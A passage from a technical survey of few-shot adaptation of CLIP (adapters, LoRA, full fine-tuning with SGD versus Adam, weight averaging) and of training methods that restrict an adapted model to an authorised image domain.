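| Dog 1 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Dog 2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Wolf 1 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Wolf 2 | 0.6 | 0.11 |

The dogs add 0.91 to their class and the wolves add 0.30 to theirs. The totals are 25.91 and 25.70, so the answer changes to "dog", with a probability of 55%. If the text scores had differed by one point instead of 0.4, the answer would not have changed. The result therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the owner has to choose for each task.

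A variant, Tip-Adapter-F, starts from the same keys but adjusts them during training. With 65 classes and 16 images per class, this means training 1,040 keys, or about 532,000 numbers. In both variants, anyone who receives the adapted model also receives a vector for each labelled image, either the original or an adjusted version, which may matter to an owner whose images are confidential.

### CLIP-LoRA: small changes inside the encoders

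Most of CLIP's weights sit in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method first developed for language models, keeps such a matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$
W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}
$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but at rank $r = 2$ its update needs only 2 × (768 + 768) = 3,072 trained numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves identically to CLIP before the first training step. After training, the owner can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard $A$ and $B$, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

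Zanella and Ben Ayed applied this to CLIP in 2024 under the name CLIP-LoRA. They adapted the query, key and value matrices, which each layer uses to work out how strongly the patches of an image, or the words of a text, should influence one another. Using rank 2 in all 12 layers of both ViT-B/16 encoders means training 184,320 numbers. Liu and colleagues used rank 16 in the image encoder only, which means training about 885,000. Their tasks had five classes with one or five labelled images each, so they trained on between 5 and 25 images, in at most 250 steps.

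Unlike CLIP-Adapter, LoRA changes how the encoder processes an image, so the output vector can include details that the original vector lacked. However, training LoRA requires computing gradients through the whole encoder.

### Full fine-tuning with few labels

Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. The standard objection is that it overfits, because about 150 million weights can fit the labels of a few dozen images in many ways, and many of these erase what CLIP learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' results seemed to confirm this, as retraining the image encoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 40 points. Gao and colleagues cited the same risk as a reason for CLIP-Adapter.

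Mrabah and colleagues tested this on the usual 11 collections, with three sizes of CLIP, 1 to 16 images per class and three random seeds. They trained every layer of both encoders and varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They kept the other settings fixed at 30 passes over the images, batches of 64 and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001.

The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight $\theta$ in proportion to its gradient $g$. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $s$, of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

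$$
\text{SGD:}\;\; \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam:}\;\; \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\varepsilon}
$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The table gives the ViT-B/16 model's average accuracy, in per cent, over the 11 collections. Without adaptation, the model scores 64.1%.

| Images per class | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8 | 10.3 |
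| 2 | 75.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 79.9 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 83.0 | 31.1 |

With Adam, full fine-tuning ruined the model, as the older view predicts. With SGD, it improved on unadapted CLIP at every training size, although it changed the same weights using the same images. On EuroSAT, the satellite collection with ten classes, training on ten labelled images in total raised accuracy from 42.2% to 73.8%. SGD with the running average $m$ but without the division by $\sqrt{s}$ did about as well as plain SGD, so the division causes the harm.

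At the first step of training, $m$ equals $g$ and $s$ equals $g^2$ (after a standard correction for the short history), so $m/\sqrt{s}$ is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. If one weight has a gradient of 10 and another has a gradient of 0.001, SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001 moves the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.0000001. Adam at the same learning rate moves both by 0.0001. Adam therefore makes sizeable changes to millions of weights that have almost no bearing on the labelled images but may matter for everything else CLIP has learned.

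Mrabah and colleagues found that, in training with one image per class, the Adam optimiser's first step was 82 times as large as SGD's on EuroSAT, 126 times on a collection of textures and 213 times on pets. They then scaled down Adam's learning rate once, at the start, so that the first steps matched. Over six collections and all training sizes, this raised Adam's average accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. In a similar test on SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different loss, Adam's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 76.6%, compared with 76.3% for SGD.

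They attribute the oversized steps to a poor estimate of $s$ from only a few images. For all three collections and both encoders, the squared gradients were smaller on one image per class than on the full training data, and dividing by too small a number makes the step too large. They also computed an idealised Adam step at the untrained starting point, which was about three times as long with averages from the few images as with averages from the full data. That effect is small compared with a factor of 82 or more, and it does not affect Adam's actual first step, whose size does not depend on the number of images. Scarce data may well enlarge the later steps, but the first step is too large because the learning rate is far too high for Adam in this setting.

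The paper's learning-rate tests fit this reading. Adam needs a rate of about 0.0000008 to match SGD's first step on the textures. The paper's comparison of learning rates, in which SGD won every time, went down only to 0.00001, which is more than ten times too high. In a further experiment, lower rates and a gradual start also restored Adam's accuracy. "Adam fails" is therefore too strong a summary, and an owner who prefers Adam can use it with a much smaller learning rate.

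The result still contradicts the older explanation that the number of trainable weights caused the damage, because SGD should then have caused it too. The mistake may have arisen because Adam works well at the same learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, which trains far fewer weights. A researcher who ran both methods with these settings would see LoRA succeed and full fine-tuning collapse, and might blame the number of weights. But the accuracies above are for the classes and collections used in training, so they do not show how much of CLIP's ability on other images survives.

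### WiSE-FT: averaging old and new weights

Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on the images used for training and lower it on images in other styles. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way and then average each weight with its original value:

$$
\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}
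$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the averaged model is the original CLIP, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fine-tuned model, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it weights the two equally. It is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set, which has over a million labelled photographs. Averaging improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points.

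Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from CLIP's original weights and, with small enough steps, stays near them, so each weight keeps its role. Over this short distance, the outputs change roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so averaging the weights has much the same effect as averaging the two models' outputs. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network, because the same weight plays a different role in each.

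Mrabah and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP using SGD with one image per class, then tested mixtures along the straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The test loss had no bump on EuroSAT or pets, where the best mixture was 85% to 87% of the way to the fine-tuned model. On textures, the best mixture was only 70% of the way, so the last part of training had made the model slightly worse on new textures. Averaging the two models could therefore help an owner slightly on textures, even without a change of domain.

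WiSE-FT is counterproductive for an owner who wants to restrict a model, because it preserves accuracy on the images that the owner wants the model to get wrong. It also needs no images or additional training. Anyone who has a fully fine-tuned model and the public base model can average their weights in seconds, so averaging is an obvious way to try to undo a restriction built into the weights.

### Comparing the methods

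Published accuracies often come from different test images and training schedules, so comparisons under a common protocol are more informative. The next table combines two results from Mrabah and colleagues. The accuracies are averages over the 11 collections, using the smaller ViT-B/32 model and eight images per class. The training times are for ViT-B/16 on SUN397, which covers 397 kinds of scene, with 16 images per class. LP++ trains a simple classifier on the image vectors and combines it with CLIP's text vectors. The version of CoOp in the table uses a separate context for each class.

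| Method | What training changes | Accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | nothing | 60.2 | 0 |
| Tip-Adapter | stored keys | 61.5 | 4 |
| CLIP-Adapter | added layer | 64.6 | 9 |
| CoOp | prompt | 72.1 | 78 |
| LP++ | classifier | 72.4 | 2 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | low-rank updates | 74.7 | 19 |
| Full fine-tuning, SGD | all layers | 75.8 | 20 |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | all layers | 24.8 | 21 |

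The two methods that successfully changed the encoders, full fine-tuning with SGD and LoRA, did best. Full fine-tuning was ahead of LoRA by 2.3 points with two images per class, 1.1 with eight and 0.8 with 16. One would expect the opposite if training many weights on few images were inherently risky. LoRA was still slightly better on some collections, such as aircraft. It was also trained with Adam, so the two methods differed in optimiser as well as in which weights they trained, and the small gap is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is better.

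LP++ may be the most useful method for someone with little time. It trains in two minutes and matches CoOp, which takes over an hour. CoOp is slow mostly because it makes 200 passes over the images, while full fine-tuning makes 30.

Tip-Adapter's poor result is harder to trust. It did much better when Catal and colleagues tested it alongside PhaseCLIP on five collections of satellite and aerial images. On EuroSAT with eight images per class, it improved on unadapted CLIP by 23 points, and Tip-Adapter-F by 32. In the tests by Mrabah and colleagues, a version with trained keys gained less than 5 points on the same collection with the same number of images. The difference in settings is the more likely cause. Mrabah and colleagues kept $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed for all 11 collections, while Catal and colleagues used the public implementation with its recommended settings, and the vote has little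 effect if $\alpha$ is too small. Mrabah and colleagues also used the smaller image encoder, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

Catal and colleagues tested eight existing methods, including unadapted CLIP. All used the ViT-B/16 model, the same test images and the same random crops and flips, with three random draws of the labelled images. Training followed the settings that each method's developers recommend. The figures below are averages over the five collections, in per cent. PhaseCLIP builds on FreqDIMFT, an earlier method.

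| Method | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.6 | 62.5 | 75.5 |
| MaPLe | 60.7 | 75.1 | 84.0 |
| CoCoOp | 62.1 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| CoOp | 63.5 | 78.9 | 86.9 |
| Tip-Adapter | 63.5 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 67.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 |
| FreqDIMFT | 70.6 | 81.1 | 89.2 |
| PhaseCLIP | 73.6 | 83.3 | 90.5 |

CLIP-Adapter is last among the adapted models at every size, as might be expected, since it keeps most of the original vector. Tip-Adapter without training matches CoOp at one image per class but falls behind as the number of labeled images grows. Learning from additional examples appears to help more than only storing them: on EuroSAT, Tip-Adapter without training stays at about 70% from 8 to 32 images, while Tip-Adapter-F, the trained version, rises from 80% to 84%.

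PhaseCLIP and FreqDIMFT both add modules inside the image encoder that describe an image, or a grid of the encoder's intermediate vectors, as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude gives the strength of a pattern with that spacing, and its phase gives the pattern's position. This description suits aerial images, which are full of repeated patterns such as furrows and rows of houses. FreqDIMFT uses only the amplitudes, whereas PhaseCLIP trains its modules first on phases and then on amplitudes. The modules contain about 2 million trained parameters.

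Catal and colleagues attribute PhaseCLIP's lead over FreqDIMFT, 1.9 points averaged over all collections and training sizes, to its use of phases. Training time may explain part of the lead, because PhaseCLIP trains for 200 passes and FreqDIMFT for 100. A variant that used amplitudes and phases together for 100 passes gained only 0.5 points. Reversing the order of the two stages, again with 200 passes, gave an average of 84.2%, compared with 84.3% for PhaseCLIP. None of the four variants they compared trained for 200 passes on amplitudes alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

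The eight methods did not include LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the satellite results do not show that PhaseCLIP beats the strongest alternatives. EuroSAT allows a rough comparison with full fine-tuning, because both studies include it with the same CLIP model. With one image per class, PhaseCLIP reached 80.1% and full fine-tuning with SGD reached 73.8%. With 16 images per class, they were nearly equal, at 92.7% and 92.2%. However, the studies used different test images and prompts, and the satellite-specific prompt alone gave Catal and colleagues a better starting point for unadapted CLIP, 47.9% instead of 42.2%. PhaseCLIP's advantage over full fine-tuning is therefore probably real only when labels are very scarce.

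### What an adaptation costs

CLIP can be adapted on a single graphics card. Catal and colleagues ran all their experiments on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. According to Mrabah and colleagues, the adapted weight matrices of ViT-B/16, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages take up about 1 GB for full fine-tuning with SGD and 2 GB with Adam, because Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight. LoRA at rank 2 needs about 0.5 GB, nearly all of it for the frozen weights. Actual memory use is higher for every method because the card must also hold the intermediate results for each batch of images.

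LoRA uses less memory than full fine-tuning but takes almost as long to train. On SUN397 it took 19 minutes instead of 20, even though it trains less than 1% as many parameters, because most of the computation is passing images through the encoder and gradients back. CLIP-Adapter and LP++ are faster because they don't pass gradients through the encoders.

The 20 minutes cover 30 passes over 6,352 images. At the same rate, 30 passes over the 160 images of a ten-class task with 16 images per class would take about half a minute. Anyone who obtains a restricted model can also train it further on this scale.

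LoRA also keeps files small, which is now a better reason to choose it than the fear of overfitting. At four bytes per number, CLIP-LoRA's rank-2 updates take up about 0.7 MB and CLIP-Adapter's layer about 0.5 MB, compared with about 600 MB for a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16. An owner with 50 tasks could store one copy of CLIP and 50 small files instead of 50 complete models totaling 30 GB.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how well CLIP already handles the images. Mrabah and colleagues got the following accuracies, in per cent, by fully fine-tuning ViT-B/16 with SGD.

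| Collection | No adaptation | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 85.2 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| Pets | 88.3 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.2 | 73.8 | 92.2 |
| Textures | 44.4 | 53.7 | 72.0 |
| Aircraft | 23.9 | 30.5 | 51.2 |

For photographs of food, which are common on the web, 16 labels per class raise accuracy by only two points. Accuracy on satellite images improves with the first label per class, while textures need more labels. The model still misclassifies almost half of the aircraft images after training on 1,600 images, because the 100 aircraft types differ only in small details. Using 16 images per class is a convention in these experiments and doesn't guarantee a usable model. On LSRS, an aerial collection with 113 classes, increasing the number of images per class from 16 to 32 raised PhaseCLIP's accuracy from 77.3% to 83.8%.

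Randomly cropping and flipping the training images can help owners who have very few labels. On EuroSAT, this raised PhaseCLIP's score by over 5 points with one or two images per class, but by almost nothing with four or more.

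## Why an adapted CLIP also works on unapproved images

In *Vision-Language Model IP Protection via Prompt-based Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt for CLIP on labelled product pictures from the Amazon domain of Office-31. The adapted model scored 79.4% on Amazon pictures. It scored higher on the DSLR photographs (87.5%) and webcam photographs (88.8%), though neither was used to train the prompt.

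The Amazon pictures are harder. Models adapted on DSLR or webcam photographs also do worst on them. Still, the result shows that an owner can't confine CLIP to one domain by choosing the training images carefully.

### How little the training domain matters

The next table shows the average accuracies of unrestricted adapted models on the three collections. The "same domain" column covers tests on the domain used for adaptation, and the "other domains" column covers tests on any other domain. The averages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for each pair of domains.

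| Collection | Same domain (%) | Other domains (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 1.3 |
| Office-Home | 85.8 | 82.7 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 84.5 | 83.2 | 1.3 |

On Mini-DomainNet, the largest of the three, accuracy is between 78.4% and 80.7% on sketches and between 89.1% and 90.6% on real photographs, whichever domain the prompt was trained on.

The Office-31 figures are less reliable. Accuracies on the other domains are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests that each test used only about 80 images. With that many images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The model adapted on DSLR photographs scored 83.8% on Amazon pictures, while the model adapted on Amazon pictures scored 79.4%, but this is a difference of only three or four images. The same reasoning suggests that the Office-Home tests used about 400 images, so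 a gap of one or two points there could also be chance. The three averages agree well enough that the overall pattern is not in doubt.

### How much of the ability CLIP already had

These results have two possible explanations. CLIP may have recognised the objects in every style before anyone adapted it. Or it may have learned something about the classes during adaptation, such as how a desk lamp differs from a table lamp, that carried over to other styles. We would need the accuracy of unadapted CLIP on the same images to tell which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues compare their restricted models only with adapted ones.

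On ImageNet-Sketch, unadapted CLIP with a single template already reaches at least 93% of the accuracy it gets with CoOp, CoCoOp or MaPLe prompts, and on ImageNet-R at least 96%. Training those prompts on ImageNet photographs improves accuracy on these other styles by only about one to three percentage points.

A comparison with conventional networks also suggests that the base model is responsible. As a baseline for their work on ownership, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks and CLIP on each of the 11 domains, then tested both on images from the same domain with and without a small added patch. On average across domains, the patch lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy from 79.2% to 56.6%, but CLIP's only from 87.0% to 85.6%. Both were trained on labelled images from the same domains, so CLIP's stability must come from its pretraining or its architecture. However,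 adding a patch changes an image much less than turning a photograph into a drawing.

This depends on how well CLIP could classify the images before adaptation, so it doesn't hold for every task. All three of these collections show everyday objects. On EuroSAT's satellite images, full fine-tuning more than doubled CLIP's accuracy, so most of the final accuracy came from the adaptation. If such a model also worked on pictures from a different satellite, much more of that success would be due to the owner's labels, and the owner would have more to lose from unapproved use.

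### Broad training data or training with language?

CLIP was trained on far more images than earlier image classifiers, and on a wider range of them. It also used captions instead of class labels, a contrastive loss, and written prompts at test time. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these differences made CLIP work so well on unfamiliar images.

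They needed a measure that would not simply reward the more accurate model, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on a variant. A curve $\beta$, fitted to many ordinary ImageNet classifiers, predicts the second from the first. The effective robustness is what remains:

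$$
\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))
$$

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set, whereas CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2, while an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 63%. This 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness.

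Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images as the source of CLIP's effective robustness, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on these images with the captions and CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

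Both networks were weak, however. The best captioned version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the second score is too low to show much difference between training methods. A further experiment on 14.8 million captioned Flickr images is more convincing. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network had no language model, yet it scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the variants, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions.

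More than a hundred combinations of templates and class names also failed to explain the effect, as did several contrastive losses applied to ImageNet images. Fang and colleagues concluded that the effect comes almost entirely from the training images, and that captions matter mainly because they let researchers collect such varied images without paying for labels. That conclusion may be slightly too strong. In a later experiment with several image styles, described below, CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers, possibly because captions contain more information than labels.

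### Drawings in the training data

Training on varied images might help CLIP recognise drawings because a wide range of photographs teaches it what objects look like in general, even if it has never seen a drawing, or because images from the web include many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by training CLIP with the drawings removed.

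OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web, which has about 200 million pairs after near-duplicates are removed. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and graphics. Classifiers trained on part of these labels then sorted the whole deduplicated collection. At a strict threshold, with 98% precision on held-out labels, the classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated collection, and 13.9% by the classifiers' less strict estimate. The corresponding figures for ImageNet's training images are 0.4% and 1.2%. If OpenAI's 400 million pairs have a similar composition, CLIP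 was trained on roughly 30 to 55 million renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million image-text pairs. The table shows the models' average accuracy (%) on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, with images of the wrong kind removed from each set.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
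| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stays about the same. The accuracy ratio between a model trained only on natural images and one trained on a random sample was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. More natural images would therefore probably not close the gap, although OpenAI's dataset is seven times the size of the largest one tested.

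The experiment also explains why CLIP did well on sketches and renditions in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They had removed from LAION all images that closely resembled pictures in the ImageNet test sets, so the result seemed to show that CLIP could generalise to new styles. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, which means the model had still trained on millions of drawings.

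Mayilvahanan and colleagues call CLIP's generalisation to new styles largely an illusion. Their results mostly support this for drawings and paintings, but 17.8% is still far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so natural images alone do teach a network something about drawings. Their explanation also hardly applies to Office-31, where all three domains consist of photographs and a model needs no experience of drawings to transfer. Product pictures and snapshots of office equipment are both common on the web, so any CLIP-style model will have trained on plenty of each.

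### Styles that were missing from the training data

An owner might hope that an adapted model won't work on an unauthorised domain if the base model wasn't trained on it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller models whose training data they could control completely. They started with captioned images that were nearly all photographs and added images in chosen styles from DomainNet, a large collection of the same kind as Mini-DomainNet. They tested every model on sketches of the same set of classes, and all the models had been trained on photographs of those classes.

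| Other images in the training data | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes in the test's answer list | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside the answer list | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes in the answer list | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9 |
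| Four other styles and sketches of all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3 |

The four other styles were clipart, infographics, paintings and quick doodles. Adding them raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, which closed 43% of the gap to the model that had trained on sketches of the tested classes. A network that has seen an object in several styles can recognise it fairly often in another. The owner therefore can't count on the model failing on unapproved images, at least when their style resembles ones in the training data.

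Training on sketches of some classes did not help with sketches of others, and even lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show, say, cats and chairs, the network learns to treat the sketch style as evidence for "cat or chair", and so mislabels a sketch of a dog. They tested this idea by training on sketches of classes that were not possible answers, so that the shortcut could not cause wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 8 or 9 points.

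The doodles were an exception. A model trained on the other styles and on doodles of some classes classified 50.7% of doodles correctly for those classes, but only 1.7% for classes whose doodles were not in the training data. Some of the training captions named the style, which could have caused the network to separate the doodles' vectors from those of other images. When Kempf and colleagues removed the style from all captions, the vectors moved closer together, but accuracy on the classes without training doodles was only 0.7%.

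Kempf and colleagues therefore examined the neurons inside the image encoder. For each class in each style, they identified the neurons that most influenced the prediction and the strongest connections between them, then compared these networks across styles. On a similarity scale, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. They conclude that transfer requires the encoder to process different styles through the same networks, and that similar final vectors are not enough. The difference is modest and concerns a single exceptional domain, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a restriction that only changes the final vectors leaves the shared networks in place.

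### What it means for domains to overlap

Papers on restricting CLIP often attribute its transfer between domains to overlap in their image vectors. Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) show this overlap in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* with a two-dimensional plot of unadapted CLIP's vectors for Mini-DomainNet, in which the four domains are thoroughly mixed. They also report that, before they changed the model, a classifier correctly identified the domain of Office-Home images only 25.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four domains.

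That number is surprisingly low, because clipart and photographs are easy to tell apart and CLIP's encoder clearly captures the difference. Wang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained small modules on the output of its layers, and their system correctly told authorised from unauthorised images in 82% to 100% of cases. Kawamura and colleagues' method trains the domain classifier together with the new prompts, so the low figure may only reflect a classifier that had not yet been trained. It is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain no information about style.

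Overlap in a weaker sense is enough to explain the transfer. As a simplification, suppose that an image vector is the sum of a part $a$ that depends on the object and a part $s$ that depends on the style. CLIP's choice between classes $c$ and $k$ depends on the difference between their similarities with the image:

$$
v\cdot t_c - v\cdot t_k = a\cdot(t_c - t_k) + s\cdot(t_c - t_k)
$$

If the style part is nearly at right angles to the differences between class vectors, the last term is close to zero. Style then raises or lowers all the similarities by nearly the same amount, so the prediction stays the same. Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with "dog", "wolf" and "cat", and a drawing of the dog has similarities 0.04 lower for all three. CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 98.2% in both cases. A detector trained on $s$ could still separate the drawings from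 the photographs.

The contrastive loss encourages this arrangement, because captions of photographs and of drawings use the same word for a dog. The arrangement is only approximate, since CLIP is less accurate on Office-Home's clipart than on its product pictures. It also helps explain why the small gain from a learned prompt carries over to other styles. CoOp changes the class vectors $t_c$, and the model compares images of every style with those same vectors.

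The equation also shows that a restriction must make the style term change which class scores highest when the style is unauthorised. Simply training the model to do badly on one domain tends to affect the others as well or to have little effect. When Kawamura and colleagues trained LP++, a classifier on CLIP's image vectors, to fail on two of Office-Home's four domains, it still classified about 81% of the images in those two domains correctly.

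### Reusing a model outside its licence

Suppose a customer has the files of a model adapted on Office-Home's product pictures and a licence that covers only such pictures. The customer can still classify clipart by passing it to the model. This takes no labels or training, because the customer already has the class vectors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such a model scored within two points of one adapted on clipart. The customer would need labels only to measure the model's accuracy, and about a hundred would give a rough estimate.

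The owner is unlikely to notice if a customer uses the model on unapproved images. When the customer runs the model on its own computer, the owner never sees the images, and the model's weights don't change. Wang and colleagues describe this reuse as implicit infringement of intellectual property. For everyday objects, though, most of the ability the customer gets for free comes from CLIP itself.

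Safety is another reason to restrict a model, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Kawamura and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a car drawn on a roadside advertisement for a real one. The operator wants the model to fail on drawings, so the operator has no reason to get around the restriction.

CLIP's terms do not limit it to particular images. OpenAI released its code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. OpenAI's model card puts all deployed uses out of scope, commercial or not, and recommends against even limited uses such as image search unless the user has thoroughly tested the model on the images in question with a fixed list of classes. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope however well the model performs. But the card is advice, and the MIT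 licence does not require users to follow it. The owner of an adapted model can set stricter terms for the prompt or weights they have added.

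## Training a classifier not to transfer

Choosing the training images carefully does not confine CLIP to one domain, so an owner has to train against transfer directly. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image classifiers to do well on one domain and badly on others that show the same classes. They called the method non-transferable learning (NTL) and its purpose applicability authorisation. Most later work builds on this approach. They also suggested a use unrelated to model theft, in which a company trains a recommendation system on adults' data so that it fails on teenagers.

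### Rewarding wrong answers

Ordinary training lowers a loss, $L_S$, on labelled images from the authorised domain, usually called the source domain in this literature. The simplest restriction subtracts a second loss, $L_A$, computed on labelled images from the domain where the model should fail. Training then lowers $L_S - L_A$ partly by raising $L_A$, which makes the model give wrong answers on those images.

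Both losses are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. With one correct class per image, these equal the cross-entropy loss used to train CoOp, which is $-\log p$ when the correct class has probability $p$. The value is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%, and it has no upper limit. A network could therefore go on lowering the total by becoming ever more confident in its wrong answers, while neglecting the authorised images. NTL prevents this with a cap:

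$$
L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A)
$$

The constant $\alpha$ weights the second loss, $L_A$. Once $\alpha L_A$ reaches $\beta$, increasing $L_A$ further has no benefit, and training only improves performance on the authorised domain.

This loss still has a weakness. A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, and a final part that turns the vector into class probabilities. The final part might learn to answer wrongly for unauthorised images while the extractor goes on giving both domains similar vectors. Someone with a few labelled images from the unauthorised domain could then retrain the final part and recover the accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied $L_A$ by a distance between the two domains' features:

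$$
L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_A\, L_{\text{dis}}), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD})
$$

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, explained below. If the features of the two domains coincide, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is zero and the loss does not reward wrong answers, so the network must both separate the domains and fail on one of them.

The paper justifies this with information theory. Mutual information $I(z;n)$ measures how much the features $z$ reveal about $n$, here the domain of the image. Research on robust classifiers usually tries to make it small, so that the features ignore style, whereas NTL tries to make it large. Because the network computes $z$ from the image $x$ alone, $z$ cannot reveal more about the class $y$ and the domain together than it does about $x$:

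$$
I(z;x) \;\ge\; I(z;y,n) \;=\; I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n)
$$

It follows that $I(z;n)$ is at most $I(z;x) - I(z;y \mid n)$. For a fixed $I(z;x)$, this upper bound rises when the features contain less information about the class within each domain. The inequality is a weak argument for the subtracted loss, because raising the bound does not by itself increase $I(z;n)$. The distance term has a more direct effect.

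### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy compares two clouds of vectors by asking whether vectors from the same cloud are more alike than vectors from different clouds. NTL measures the likeness of two vectors with a Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Let $P$ be the distribution of features from the authorised domain and $Q$ that of features from the other domain. Then

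$$
\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over randomly drawn pairs. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. As a simple case, suppose every authorised image had one and the same feature vector and every unauthorised image had another, at distance $d$. The discrepancy would be $2 - 2e^{-d^2}$, which is 1.26 at a distance of 1 and 1.96 at a distance of 2. Moving the clouds further apart than that makes almost no difference.

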